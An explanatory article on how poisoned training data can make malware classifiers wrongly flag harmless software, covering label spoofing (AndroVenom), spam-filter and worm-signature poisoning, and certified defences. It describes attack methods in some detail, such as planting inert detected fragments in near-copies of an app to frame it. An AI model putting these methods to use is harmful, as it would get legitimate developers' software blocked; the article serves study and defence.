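# Legitimate software wrongly flagged as malicious because of corrupted training data

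## How a program comes to be labelled malicious

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. In computer security, it can lead an antivirus product to flag a harmless program as malicious even though nobody has altered the program. The running example here is a hypothetical mapping app that continuously reads the phone's location and sends it to a server. Spyware does the same, so a security product needs other evidence to tell them apart. What counts as evidence depends largely on past examples labelled by people or, more often, by other software.

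Google's *Malware* policy page, which sets out the categories that Android's built-in scanner, Play Protect, uses, defines spyware as software that collects or shares data for reasons unrelated to its legitimate function, or without adequate notice. Under this definition, a mapping app that sends a location to fetch a route is not spyware. But a scanner cannot read purpose or consent directly from a program file, so its makers need a way to reach a verdict from the permissions, code and network addresses the file contains.

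### Signatures, features and thresholds

An antivirus engine does much of its work by comparing files with stored signatures, which are patterns or file fingerprints from known malware, and flagging any file that matches one. Human analysts write signatures when they find new malicious code, and software can generate them too, as Lan, Demetrio and colleagues explain in *Trust Under Siege*, a study of attacks on Android malware detection. Matching is fast and raises few false alarms, but it does little against malware that nobody has seen before.

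Malware classifiers, which are meant to fill that gap, are machine-learning models that learn from labelled programs to tell malicious ones from harmless ones. They work on features, which are measured properties of a program, such as a permission it requests or a function it calls. Drebin, a well-known feature set for Android, records permissions, calls to system functions and network addresses as a long row of ones and zeros, with one digit per property. Feature sets for Windows programs can be more elaborate. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 3.2 million labelled files, describes each Windows program with 2,568 numbers, which cover its size, the text inside it, its code-signing certificate and much else.

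In the simplest kind of classifier, training gives every feature a weight, and a program's score is a sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is 1 if the program has the feature and 0 if it does not. A weight is generally positive when the feature appears mostly in programs labelled malicious, and negative when it appears mostly in those labelled harmless. The mapping app's location permission might raise its score, and its use of a common map-drawing library might lower it. If the total exceeds a set value, the decision threshold, the classifier classifies the program as malicious. Other models combine features in more complicated ways (Joyce and colleagues use a large set of decision trees), but they also produce a score and compare it with a threshold. The weights come from the labels, which are the procedure's only source of information about what spyware is.

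A harmless program that a security product flags as malicious is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of harmless programs flagged, and the detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious programs flagged. The developer picks the threshold, and raising it lowers both rates, so the product flags fewer harmless programs but misses more malicious ones. According to *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020), a study of how to patch classifiers already in use, developers usually start from a target false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and adjust the threshold until the model meets it.

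That does not keep every harmless program from being flagged. The same study describes 58 harmless files that a detector of malicious macros (small programs inside office documents) repeatedly flagged across several versions of the model. Most of the files came from two commercial financial tools. Their macros were large and complex and behaved much like malicious ones. A threshold high enough to clear them would also have cleared almost everything else, including malware.

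### From a submitted file to a training label

Anyone can upload a program to VirusTotal, the best-known multi-scanner service, which runs submitted files through many antivirus engines and shares the verdicts. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service checks submissions with more than 70 scanners and blocklists, then sends the results to the submitter and to the participating companies, which use them to improve their own systems. Premium customers may also receive the file's contents.

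If 34 of 72 engines flag an Android app, the service reports 34/72, and whoever is building a dataset has to decide how many detections are enough to label the app malicious. Cut-offs vary a good deal. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) requires at least ten engines for the malicious apps in one experiment. *MH-1M* (2025), which presents a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, compares classifiers trained on labels from several cut-offs and recommends a cut-off of four engines. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) discusses a cut-off at 30% of the engines and notes that there is nothing special about that number. If six engines flag the mapping app, it is therefore labelled malware under the four-engine cut-off but not under the ten-engine one.

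Joyce and colleagues describe a current labelling rule in unusual detail. They fetched the VirusTotal report on each file within a day of its first submission, and again 90 or more days later. They made sure that every apparently harmless file had a fresh scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, because engines often detect new malware late. They labelled a file malicious if five or more engines flagged it, leaving out engines with known ties to one another, such as a shared licence or owner, and harmless if no engine flagged it. They discarded the rest.

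The waiting period gives engines time to detect malware they missed at first. Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 files that no engine had flagged at first and that later met the rule for malware. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), which presents a dataset of Mac malware, also reports files with no detections that turned out to have links to malicious behaviour. In that dataset, a file with no detections is therefore marked as harmless with high confidence only if there is some further sign that it comes from a trustworthy source.

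The files discarded from the middle band are, according to the 2020 survey, either malware that is hard to detect or harmless programs that look malicious for some reason. If two engines out of 70 wrongly flag the mapping app, Joyce and colleagues' rule drops it from the data. The harmless programs that remain are ones that no engine flagged, so the classifier trains on few of those it is most likely to get wrong.

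*Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how a security company typically trains a malware classifier. The company acquires labelled files in bulk from a threat-intelligence platform and may add a small set of its own vetted files. Software extracts the features, and a learning algorithm fits the model to them. The company then ships the model to customers, whose machines apply it to programs that were not in the training data. An engine's verdict on one file can therefore affect how the model classifies others.

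Developers reuse antivirus verdicts because they need far more labels than people can supply. Severi and colleagues estimate that satisfactory detection requires tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Deciding by hand whether a single unknown program is malicious takes training and a lot of labour, and the 2020 survey calls manual labelling of large collections impractical. This may be starting to change with Microsoft's *Project Ire*, an AI system that reverse-engineers a file without any prior label and builds a chain of evidence for its verdict, roughly as a human analyst would. For now, though, the public datasets rely on antivirus verdicts. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the labels of several standard research collections to these verdicts, some from a single company and some from VirusTotal's pooled results.

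Reusing the engines' verdicts also copies their mistakes, which field measurements show are common enough to matter. Arp and colleagues list inaccurate labels among ten recurring pitfalls of security research. They advise researchers to check a sample of labels by hand and to wait until the verdicts have stopped changing before labelling.

### Why a low error rate still produces many false alarms

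Harmless programs vastly outnumber malicious ones, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. For example, a product with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 95% that scans 1,000,000 harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones would raise 1,000 false alarms and make 950 correct detections, so slightly more than half of its flags would be wrong. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would raise 10,000 false alarms for the same 950 correct detections, and about 91% of its flags would be wrong.

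In general, if a product scans H harmless files and M malicious ones, with false positive rate F and detection rate D, the share of its flags that are wrong is

H·F / (H·F + M·D)

People who consider F and D but ignore H and M commit the base-rate fallacy. Arp and colleagues illustrate it with a milder imbalance of one malicious case for every hundred harmless ones. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious cases at a 1% false positive rate still raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

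Published test results are easy to misread for this reason. Joyce and colleagues' baseline classifier detects 94.48% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. Their test set holds 303,000 harmless and 303,000 malicious files, so only about one flag in a hundred is wrong. With the imbalance in the example above, more than nine in ten of the classifier's flags would be wrong. Microsoft Research's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* gives a precision of 0.98 (98% of flags were correct), a detection rate of 83% and a false positive rate of 2% for an early trial of Project Ire on Windows drivers. Those three figures are consistent only if about half of the drivers were malicious. At the same detection and false positive rates, precision would be lower where malware is rarer.

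| Rates applied to 1,000,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious files | False positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Correct detections | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, strict | 0.1% | 95% | 1,000 | 950 | 51% |
| Worked example, loose | 1% | 95% | 10,000 | 950 | 91% |
| Joyce and colleagues' baseline | 1% | 94.48% | 10,000 | 945 | 91% |
| Driver trial by Microsoft Research | 2% | 83% | 20,000 | 830 | 96% |

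The last two rows assume that the rates would stay the same for a different mix of files, which may well not be exactly true. Still, they show why Joyce and colleagues say that many detection tasks call for false positive rates below 0.1%. If corrupted training data raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, accuracy would change little, but there would be ten times as many false alarms.

### Ordinary error, altered files and corrupted data

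The mapping app could be wrongly flagged without any attacker. The closest documented case is Traccar Client, a legitimate app that reports a phone's position to a tracking server. Around 2021, Vachez Jerome reported a malware warning on a Samsung phone in the support forum thread *Traccar Client detected as a malware by Google Play Store*, and others soon described the same thing. Anton Tananaev traced the warning to the McAfee scanner that Samsung pre-installs and called it a false positive. Nobody in the thread established why the scanner flagged the app, and there is no sign of poisoning.

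Two other cases do have a known trigger. In *When the world was against Malloc*, Terzi (2022) recounts how five antivirus companies identified her firm's anti-spyware app as spyware. One of them eventually explained that the app contained a list of internet domains used by real spyware. The app carried the list to search for those domains, so the engines had matched a real pattern but wrongly treated it as a sign of spyware.

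Scanners can also flag a harmless app because of the permissions it requests. *How reliable are Malware Scans for Android Apps?*, from the app repository IzzyOnDroid, examines an open-source text-messaging app that seven engines on VirusTotal had flagged. In its tests, the flags disappeared when testers removed the file listing the app's name, version and permissions. Two engines flagged that file on its own, although it contains no code to run. A second messaging app gave less dramatic results, so the finding may not generalise far. But a mapping app, with its location and network permissions, is exposed to the same kind of error.

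Errors can also come from training data that nobody corrupted on purpose. Arp and colleagues found that in a popular archive of Android apps, most apps with ten or more detections came from Chinese app markets, while the harmless ones came overwhelmingly from Google Play. They trained a classifier on Drebin features with that mixture, then again with malicious and harmless apps all from Google Play. The detection rate fell from 96% to 85%, apparently because the first classifier had relied partly on where an app came from.

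An attacker can alter the file instead of the model. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, calls this an evasion attack, in which the attacker modifies an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Malware authors do this to make malicious programs pass as harmless. To get the mapping app flagged this way, someone would have to change the copy that the scanner examines, and the developer's unaltered copy would still pass.

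Corrupted training data or labels change the model without changing the app, so the model gives the wrong verdict on every copy of the mapping app, including the one on the developer's own machine. The developer can compare the file byte for byte with the original and find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in a dataset the developer has never seen. The following sections cover this cause. It is hard to say how often it happens, because from the outside it looks just like ordinary error.

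### Kinds of poisoning

Untargeted poisoning aims to make a classifier worse in general, for example by raising its false positive rate until its owner has to switch it off. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and Lan and colleagues also use the term denial of service. Targeted poisoning aims to change the verdict on one chosen program and leave the rest unchanged. A competitor who wanted the mapping app off people's phones would choose this. According to NIST, untargeted poisoning generally degrades the usual performance measures enough to be noticed. Targeted poisoning may have no visible effect on them, because they average one wrong verdict with hundreds of thousands of right ones.

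In another attack, backdoor poisoning, the attacker teaches the model to react to a hidden mark and later puts that mark on the file to be misjudged. Severi and colleagues used it in their study to get malware past a classifier. The attacker must change the file as well as the training data, so backdoor poisoning does not describe what happens to an untouched mapping app.

Attack methods differ in what the attacker can change. In a label-flipping attack, someone with access to the labels changes "harmless" to "malicious" on chosen examples and leaves the files as they are. In a clean-label attack, the attacker can alter or contribute files but cannot control their labels, which the usual process assigns. Lan and colleagues add the dirty-label attack, in which the attacker controls both the files and the labels.

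Antivirus engines that match signatures react to small, specific patterns, as Yang and colleagues point out, while a classifier sums up the program as a whole. A small alteration to a file can therefore reverse the engines' verdict while barely changing the file's features. This weakens the long-held view that the clean-label case, in which the attacker doesn't control the labels, is the realistic one for malware data. Outsiders can submit files to VirusTotal, but the engines assign the labels, and Severi and colleagues argued in 2020 that it would be extremely hard for an attacker to control the engines' combined output. NIST still uses malware files labelled by antivirus signatures as its example of a clean-label setting.

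Lan and colleagues named this attack label spoofing. The attacker alters a harmless file so that antivirus engines label it malicious, in order to corrupt data that reuses the label. The attack doesn't fit neatly into any older category, because the attacker changes only the file and the engines supply the false label. It threatens anyone who collects files and verdicts to train a new classifier; Lan and colleagues do not assume that antivirus companies retrain their main engines on VirusTotal submissions. If altered copies of the mapping app enter such a collection labelled "malicious", the classifier learns from programs with almost the same features as the real app, and may then flag the real app, even though nobody has altered it.

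## Why a few wrong labels can change a verdict: theory and the first demonstrations

A malware training set can hold hundreds of thousands or millions of programs, so a few altered copies of the mapping app usually have little effect on the classifier's overall accuracy. But they can still change its verdict on the mapping app, because that verdict can depend mostly on the training examples that resemble the app, and there may be only a dozen of those.

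### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Researchers often describe poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. The defender fits a model to data that include the poison, and the attacker chooses the poison with that in mind. Lan and colleagues write the problem in essentially this form, though without the limit b:

Defender: g_P = the model g in G that minimises L(g, C ∪ P)

Attacker: P* = the set P, of at most b examples, that maximises E(g_P, T)

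C is the clean training data, P is the poison, and C ∪ P is the two combined. G is the family of models the defender considers, such as every possible choice of weights in a weighted sum of features. L is the training loss, which grows as a model's outputs depart from the training labels. Training picks the model with the lowest loss, g_P, where the subscript shows that the model depends on P. In the attacker's line, T is the set of programs on which the attacker wants mistakes, E is the model's error on T, judged by the true labels, and b is the most examples the attacker can add. P* is the best poison within that limit.

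Poisoning is untargeted if T contains all the test programs and targeted if T contains only the mapping app. An attacker who wanted false alarms in general could let T be all the harmless programs. The targeted attack doesn't require other verdicts to stay the same, but they tend to when b is small and the poison resembles little besides the target.

An attacker can rarely solve the problem exactly, because they would have to work out the trained model for every candidate set of poisoned examples. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang note in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) that such two-level problems are intractable in general, though workable shortcuts exist. An obvious shortcut for causing a false alarm on one app is to add near-copies of it labelled "malicious", and Lan and colleagues use a version of this.

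To solve the formula, the attacker also needs to know the clean data and the defender's training method. Steinhardt and colleagues deliberately assume this knowledge, because a defence that relies on secrecy is weak and a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details. Real attackers will usually know less, which makes their attacks less effective.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier compares the mapping app with every program in its training set and counts the features on which they differ. Programs that differ on only a few features are the app's neighbours. The app's score is the share of its neighbours that carry the label "malicious":

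score = m / (m + h)

Here m is the number of neighbours labelled malicious and h the number labelled harmless. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

The app's first 12 neighbours are other mapping and navigation apps, all labelled harmless, so its score is 0. An attacker then gets five near-copies of the app into the training set with the label "malicious". The score rises to 5/17, or 0.29, which is still below a decision threshold of 0.5. With twenty copies it is 20/32, or 0.63, and the classifier flags the app, even though the original 12 neighbours still have their correct labels.

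Twenty copies in a training set of 32,000 programs give a poisoning ratio of about 0.06%. They affect only programs that have the copies as neighbours. If a test set of 10,000 programs included three such apps and the classifier now got all three wrong, its accuracy would fall by 0.03 percentage points. A developer who retrains regularly would probably see larger changes between versions of the classifier. Besides the target, the apps most likely to be misclassified are those most similar to it, such as older versions or rival apps built from the same components.

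A higher decision threshold makes the attack more expensive. For a threshold τ, the classifier flags the app only when

m > h × τ / (1 − τ)

With 12 harmless neighbours, that means 13 copies at a threshold of 0.5 but 109 at 0.9. The number of copies needed rises in proportion to the number of harmless neighbours.

| Decision threshold | Copies needed against 12 harmless neighbours | Against 60 | Against 120 |
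|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 61 | 121 |
| 0.75 | 37 | 181 | 361 |
| 0.9 | 109 | 541 | 1,081 |

The most demanding case in the table takes 3.4% of a 32,000-item training set, more than fifty times the share that twenty copies make up. It is therefore much harder to get an app of a common type wrongly flagged, because the data contains many correctly labelled apps like it, than an unusual one such as a small developer's niche product.

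If the attacker changes too many features, the copies are no longer neighbours of the real app and add nothing to m, however many there are. Label spoofing therefore relies on alterations that barely change a file's features.

The effect of the mislabelled copies depends partly on the scoring rule. A classifier that used only the 11 nearest programs would be easier to fool, because six copies closer to the mapping app than any genuine neighbour would form a majority, however many similar harmless programs were further away. In a weighted sum of features, by contrast, the app shares most of its weights with thousands of other programs. Copies labelled malicious push those weights up, but every harmless program with the same features pushes them back down. The easiest weights to move are those for features that few other programs have, such as the address of the app's own server. Experiments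 are needed to show whether these weights can move far enough to change the verdict, and the early ones used email and network traffic instead of apps.

### Making a spam filter block legitimate mail

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that had been downloaded more than 700,000 times, learns a score for each word from labelled mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried to make it block legitimate messages. In one of their motivating cases, which is similar to that of the mapping app, a company competing for a contract wants to stop the customer from seeing its rivals' bids.

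They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps every week, on the mail it receives. The attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers, and every attack message enters the training data as spam. That label is correct because the messages are unsolicited. As in label spoofing, the attacker supplies the content and relies on the defender's usual process to label it.

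Before a correction for rare words, SpamBayes scores a word as

word score = s / (s + l)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and l is the share of legitimate messages that do. Take an inbox of 2,500 spam and 2,500 legitimate messages in which a rival company's name appears in 20 legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. If 100 attack messages containing the name arrive and go into the spam pile, s becomes 100/2,600, or 3.8%, while l stays at 0.8%. The score jumps to about 0.83. These figures are illustrative, but the arithmetic is the filter's own.

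SpamBayes gives each message a score between 0 and 1 by combining the scores of up to 150 of the message's most telling words. By default, it treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues consider marking a legitimate message unsure nearly as bad as marking it spam, because many users would have to look for it in a separate folder.

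In the untargeted version of their attack, called the dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues filled each attack message with a huge vocabulary, so that almost any later legitimate message would contain words the filter now associated with spam. One variant used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, or 1%, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would get no benefit from the filter at that point.

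The 1% figure understates the attack because a poisoning ratio counts examples, and some examples can have far more influence than others. The attack messages were so long that, at a dose of 2%, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

Nelson and colleagues call the targeted version the focused attack. It aims at one message that the victim has not yet received. The attacker guesses some of its words and sends spam that contains them. They chose 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and attacked each one separately, starting from a clean inbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, the attack changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. A well-informed attacker could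 keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

Three hundred messages are 6% of the original inbox (the paper's figure of 16% doesn't match its own numbers), so blocking one message took a larger share of the training examples than disrupting the whole filter did. This is probably because most words in a target message also appear in other legitimate mail, which keeps their shared scores down, and because the attacker had to guess the words. Framing a published app is easier in one respect, because the attacker can copy the app.

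The focused attack was harder to catch than the dictionary attack. A check that measured how each training message affected verdicts on other mail identified all the dictionary messages but could not tell focused ones from ordinary spam. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets, and SpamBayes is a simple filter that treats words as independent. Still, the experiment showed that an outsider with no access to the labels could make a widely used filter reject a particular legitimate email.

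### Allergy attacks on worm signatures

Two years earlier, Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok had shown something similar for network signatures. In the early 2000s, self-copying programs called worms spread across the internet faster than analysts could write signatures for them, so researchers built systems to write the signatures automatically. One such system, Autograph (Kim and Karp, 2004), monitors traffic entering a network and extracts recurring byte strings from the traffic that comes from suspicious sources. A filter at the network's edge can then block anything containing those strings.

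Chung and Mok (2006) gave the name "allergy attack" to tricking an automatic signature generator into producing signatures that match normal traffic. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* gives two conditions for success. The system has to flag the attacker's traffic as suspicious, and the signature it extracts from that traffic has to match the legitimate requests the attacker wants to block. Label spoofing has to meet much the same conditions.

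In the test against Autograph, the attacking machines first probed the network for weaknesses, so Autograph classed them as suspicious. They then sent pieces of ordinary web page requests, and Autograph treated the recurring pieces as signs of a worm.

The attack used two machines, which together made about 3,000 connections in each round. It targeted requests for three pages on a university website, with ten rounds against each. Autograph has a list of strings from normal traffic that it must not use as signatures, and Chung and Mok made the test harder by filling that list with content from the three target requests and from requests for five related pages. Even so, at every setting where the pieces were long enough for Autograph to use, at least 8 of the 10 rounds produced one or more signatures, and a single signature is enough to block the target. Many of the signatures were so broad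 that they would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer, then a leading browser.

Chung and Mok recorded the attack traffic and fed it to Autograph offline, so no live network lost service. The test left out the other suspicious traffic that a working system would receive. They argued that a real attacker could overcome that background traffic by using more machines, which seems plausible, but they did not test it.

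Chung and Mok objected to the obvious remedy of comparing each new signature with a store of normal traffic and discarding any that match. Some of their objections were practical, including the memory and time it would take. Their more basic objection was that an attacker can target traffic that does not exist yet. For example, many news sites put the date in their web addresses, so a signature that matches next month's addresses will match nothing in a store of last month's traffic. The signature will pass the check and start blocking readers when those addresses come into use.

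Their follow-up paper, *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), examines this remedy in detail. It presents two attacks that get past a check against stored traffic and tests them on two other signature generators, Polygraph and Hamsa. It estimates that the attacks would block between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google. Even 10% would be a serious outage for a large website.

Chung and Mok traced the weakness to what they call semantic-free signature generation. The vulnerable systems look for whatever suspicious traffic has in common, without checking whether the common part helps a worm do anything. Chung and Mok classed another system, Vigilante, as not vulnerable. It replays an attack in isolation and derives its filter from the steps by which the input took control of a program, and an ordinary web request does not take control of a program. The same criticism applies to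 a malware classifier, since it learns what is malicious only from labels.

Most later research on poisoning malware classifiers instead studied how to let malware through, as in the backdoor attack by Severi and colleagues. That emphasis is understandable, since malware writers have an obvious reason to want this, while fewer people gain from a false alarm. Lan and colleagues studied an attacker who wants antivirus engines to flag a file. They call such an attacker counterintuitive and believe they were the first to study one. That may be right for antivirus labels, but the allergy attacks had exploited much the same idea against network filters two decades earlier. There are therefore far more results on missed malware than on harmless programs wrongly flagged, and findings about missed malware do not automatically apply to false alarms.

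### What provable bounds guarantee

Testing a defence against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack that nobody has tried. Some researchers have therefore looked for mathematical limits on what any attacker could achieve with a given amount of poisoned data. Two of the best-known results give different guarantees, and only one applies to a single app.

Steinhardt and colleagues bound the average loss over all test examples. Their defender first applies a filter that removes outliers, for instance examples that lie too far from the average of their class, and then trains a model on what remains. The bound is approximately

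worst average loss ≤ the minimum over models g of [average loss of g on clean data + ε × largest loss of g on any one example the filter would accept]

where ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The reasoning takes a few steps. If there are enough data, the loss on new examples is close to the loss on the clean training data. That loss can't exceed the loss on clean and poisoned data together, because losses are never negative. And for any fixed model, the attacker can do no more damage than by placing all the poison at the single worst point that the filter lets through.

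The guarantee assumes that the training set is large enough for training and test losses to be close, and that the filter does not remove clean examples the model needs. It also assumes that the loss is convex, which roughly means that training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The loss is convex for the linear models in their experiments but not for deep neural networks. Because the method needs clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a tool for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a finished product.

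In their experiments, the damage from poisoning depended heavily on the dataset. They tested two image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of dogs and fish, using an ideal filter based on the true average of each class. Even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data (23% of the combined data), no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, and the bounds guaranteed errors of at most 7% and 10%. On a set of film reviews, poison equal to only 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%, despite the same kind of ideal filter. The reviews have tens of thousands of features, one for each distinct word, and most are irrelevant, which makes it easier for an attacker to get poisoned examples past the filter.

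Android feature sets such as Drebin resemble the reviews more than the images, which suggests that malware data may be easy to attack, although Steinhardt and colleagues did not test any malware data. Copies of the mapping app labelled malicious might also pass an outlier filter quite easily, because the app has much in common with real spyware.

Real defenders have no ideal filter and must estimate each class average from data that may already contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues modelled this on the digits, poison equal to 30% of the clean data shifted the averages enough to let harmful examples past the filter, and the error rose from 1% to 40%. When poison was at most 5% of the clean data, they could still certify that the image datasets were safe.

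None of this protects one particular program, because a model whose average error is guaranteed to stay below 7% could still give the wrong verdict on the mapping app every time. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee for each individual input. The method splits the training set into many separate parts, trains one model on each part, and takes a vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example, so adding or removing one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

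If v₁ models vote for the winning verdict and v₂ for the runner-up, the verdict is certain to survive any set of up to

r = (v₁ − v₂) / 2

insertions or deletions, rounded down and with a small adjustment for ties. Suppose 1,000 models vote on the mapping app and 900 call it harmless. The gap is 800, so no set of 400 added examples can change the verdict, whatever those examples contain. Twenty near-copies could change at most twenty votes. But if the vote were 515 to 485, the guarantee would cover only about 15 additions, and twenty copies might be enough.

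This result holds however the data are distributed and however clever the attacker is. It requires training to be fully repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model, and it counts an altered training example as two changes, one deletion and one insertion. It guarantees only that poison within the limit will not change the verdict. If the models would have flagged the mapping app anyway through ordinary error, the guarantee covers that wrong verdict too.

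The drawback is that each model learns from a small fraction of the data, which tends to make it less accurate and the votes closer. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions. The number fell to nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, and to 20 on German traffic signs. If malware classification behaved like CIFAR-10, 20 copies of the mapping app would exceed the guarantee for a typical program. The attack might still fail, but the theorem would no longer rule out its success.

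A variant of the method gives stronger guarantees, covering more than 600 changed labels on the digits and more than 300 on the photographs, but it assumes that the attacker can change only labels, not examples. In label spoofing the attacker contributes new files, so only the weaker general guarantee applies. That guarantee also requires a cap on the number of poisoned examples, and a dataset built from public submissions has no built-in cap.

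Better guarantees of this kind may be hard to find. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. With N = 32,000 and n = 1,600, the limit would be about 20. If the conjecture is true, voting among separately trained models is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible from few examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes several variants of this voting method, including one that trains each model on a random sample of the data and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of certainty.

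## Experiments on Android apps

The experiments on email and worm signatures didn't test whether mislabelled examples could make a malware classifier wrongly flag a particular app. Lan and colleagues studied this on Android with an attack they call AndroVenom. Their experiment is the Android one closest to the mapping app's situation, but they tested the steps of the attack separately. None of their altered apps went from VirusTotal into a training set that was then used to train a classifier.

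### How AndroVenom works

The attacker takes a harmless app and adds a fragment, a small file that antivirus engines already detect as malware. The app never runs the fragment, so it behaves as before. Engines that match signatures still detect the fragment and flag the app.

The classifiers in the study use features such as permissions and function calls, which are the same in the altered app as in the original. They do not examine the part of the app that holds the fragment. A training set that includes the altered app therefore contains a program that has ordinary features but is labeled "malicious". After training on enough such examples, a classifier treats those features as suspicious even in apps that never contained a fragment.

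The attack should be weaker against a classifier whose features include the fragment, because training could then put weight on the fragment instead of the ordinary features. Yang and colleagues criticise AndroVenom for depending on this known gap in the features and for being unable to make malware look harmless. Lan and colleagues themselves recommend adding the neglected content to the features, and they report that no prominent Android classifier included it when they wrote. The Android features that Joyce and colleagues use do cover the bytes of the whole file, so they reflect the fragment to some extent, but a fragment this small would probably change them very little.

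To frame a chosen app, the attacker makes several copies of it and adds a fragment to each. The copies also need slightly different features, so that they surround the real app instead of sitting at one point. Lan and colleagues propose varying the features by adding function calls that never run but that a feature extractor still counts.

### Whether antivirus engines supply the false label

Lan and colleagues began with 20,769 harmless apps from 50 Google Play categories. They successfully unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 of them, and made a second version of each with a fragment inside. They then submitted 160 randomly chosen altered apps to VirusTotal. They kept the number small to avoid polluting data that other people use, and had the files deleted afterwards.

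Engines flagged all 160 altered apps, so the true success rate for apps like these is very probably above 98%. On average, 13 ± 2 of the 62 engines then available flagged each app. Software that sorts engines' verdicts into malware families put every altered app in the family its fragment came from, so an attacker could also choose which kind of malware the app would be mistaken for.

Rebuilding an app replaces the developer's digital signature, which might itself look suspicious. Lan and colleagues therefore also submitted all 20,284 apps rebuilt without a fragment, and no engine flagged any of them. This is good evidence that the fragments caused the detections.

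Lan and colleagues measured an average of 13 detections, but their introduction gives the average as 20. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, has the same mismatch. The higher figure may come from the fragments, which they selected because more than 20 engines flagged them on their own. It is also close to the result in two cases they describe, where 22 of 62 engines flagged the altered app.

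The difference matters for some labelling rules. Thirteen detections meet the cut-offs of four and ten engines described earlier, but not the cut-off of 15 used in APIGraph, an Android dataset that *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) examines. They also fall short of a cut-off of 30% of the engines, since 13 of 62 is 21%. Thirteen is well above the five that Joyce and colleagues require, but that rule relies on a later scan, and Lan and colleagues do not report whether the detections lasted.

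Lan and colleagues also ran a larger test that would not add to VirusTotal's data. They installed 14 security products on emulated Android phones and disconnected the phones from the internet. Nine of the products still worked. Each of the 19,067 altered apps that could be installed was flagged by at least one of the nine, but by only about two on average. (The paper prints this average as 2%, but it is presumably a count, since even one product in nine is 11%.) Lan and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the phone products' smaller signature databases and to the lack of an internet connection, since these products often consult the company's servers.

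The phone result provides little evidence about poisoning, because dataset builders take their labels from VirusTotal. But it shows that VirusTotal verdicts are a poor predictor of what phone users see. In one case, three of the nine phone products flagged an altered app that none of the same companies' engines on VirusTotal had flagged.

### Untargeted poisoning

Lan and colleagues simulated the rest of the attack. Their main dataset has about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious, collected between September 2022 and April 2023. They trained classifiers on 80% of the apps, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this with ten different random splits. For the untargeted attack, they chose harmless training apps at random and treated them as if engines had labelled them malicious.

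Lan and colleagues used three sets of features: Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan. They tried Drebin, which had 732,800 features in this dataset, with a linear model (a weighted sum of features), boosted trees (a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) and a neural network. MaMaDroid records how likely one kind of function call is to follow another, and MalScan measures how central sensitive functions are in an app's network of calls. They paired each of these two with a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote.

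The table gives the share of harmless test apps that each classifier flagged. The detection rate stays at 95% for the Drebin models and 90% for the other two, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

| Features and model | No poison | 1% poison | 5% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 1.7% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 12.0% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
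| Drebin, neural network | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6.9% | 13.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| MalScan, random forest | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.6% |

Every classifier got worse as the poisoning increased, but 1% poisoning did little damage. In a scan of a million harmless apps, it would raise the boosted trees' false alarms from 6,000 to 7,000 and the linear model's from 17,000 to 22,000. The large effects appear at 20% poisoning, where the linear model would raise 120,000 false alarms. That level requires 6,575 mislabelled apps, about 40% of the harmless apps in the training set.

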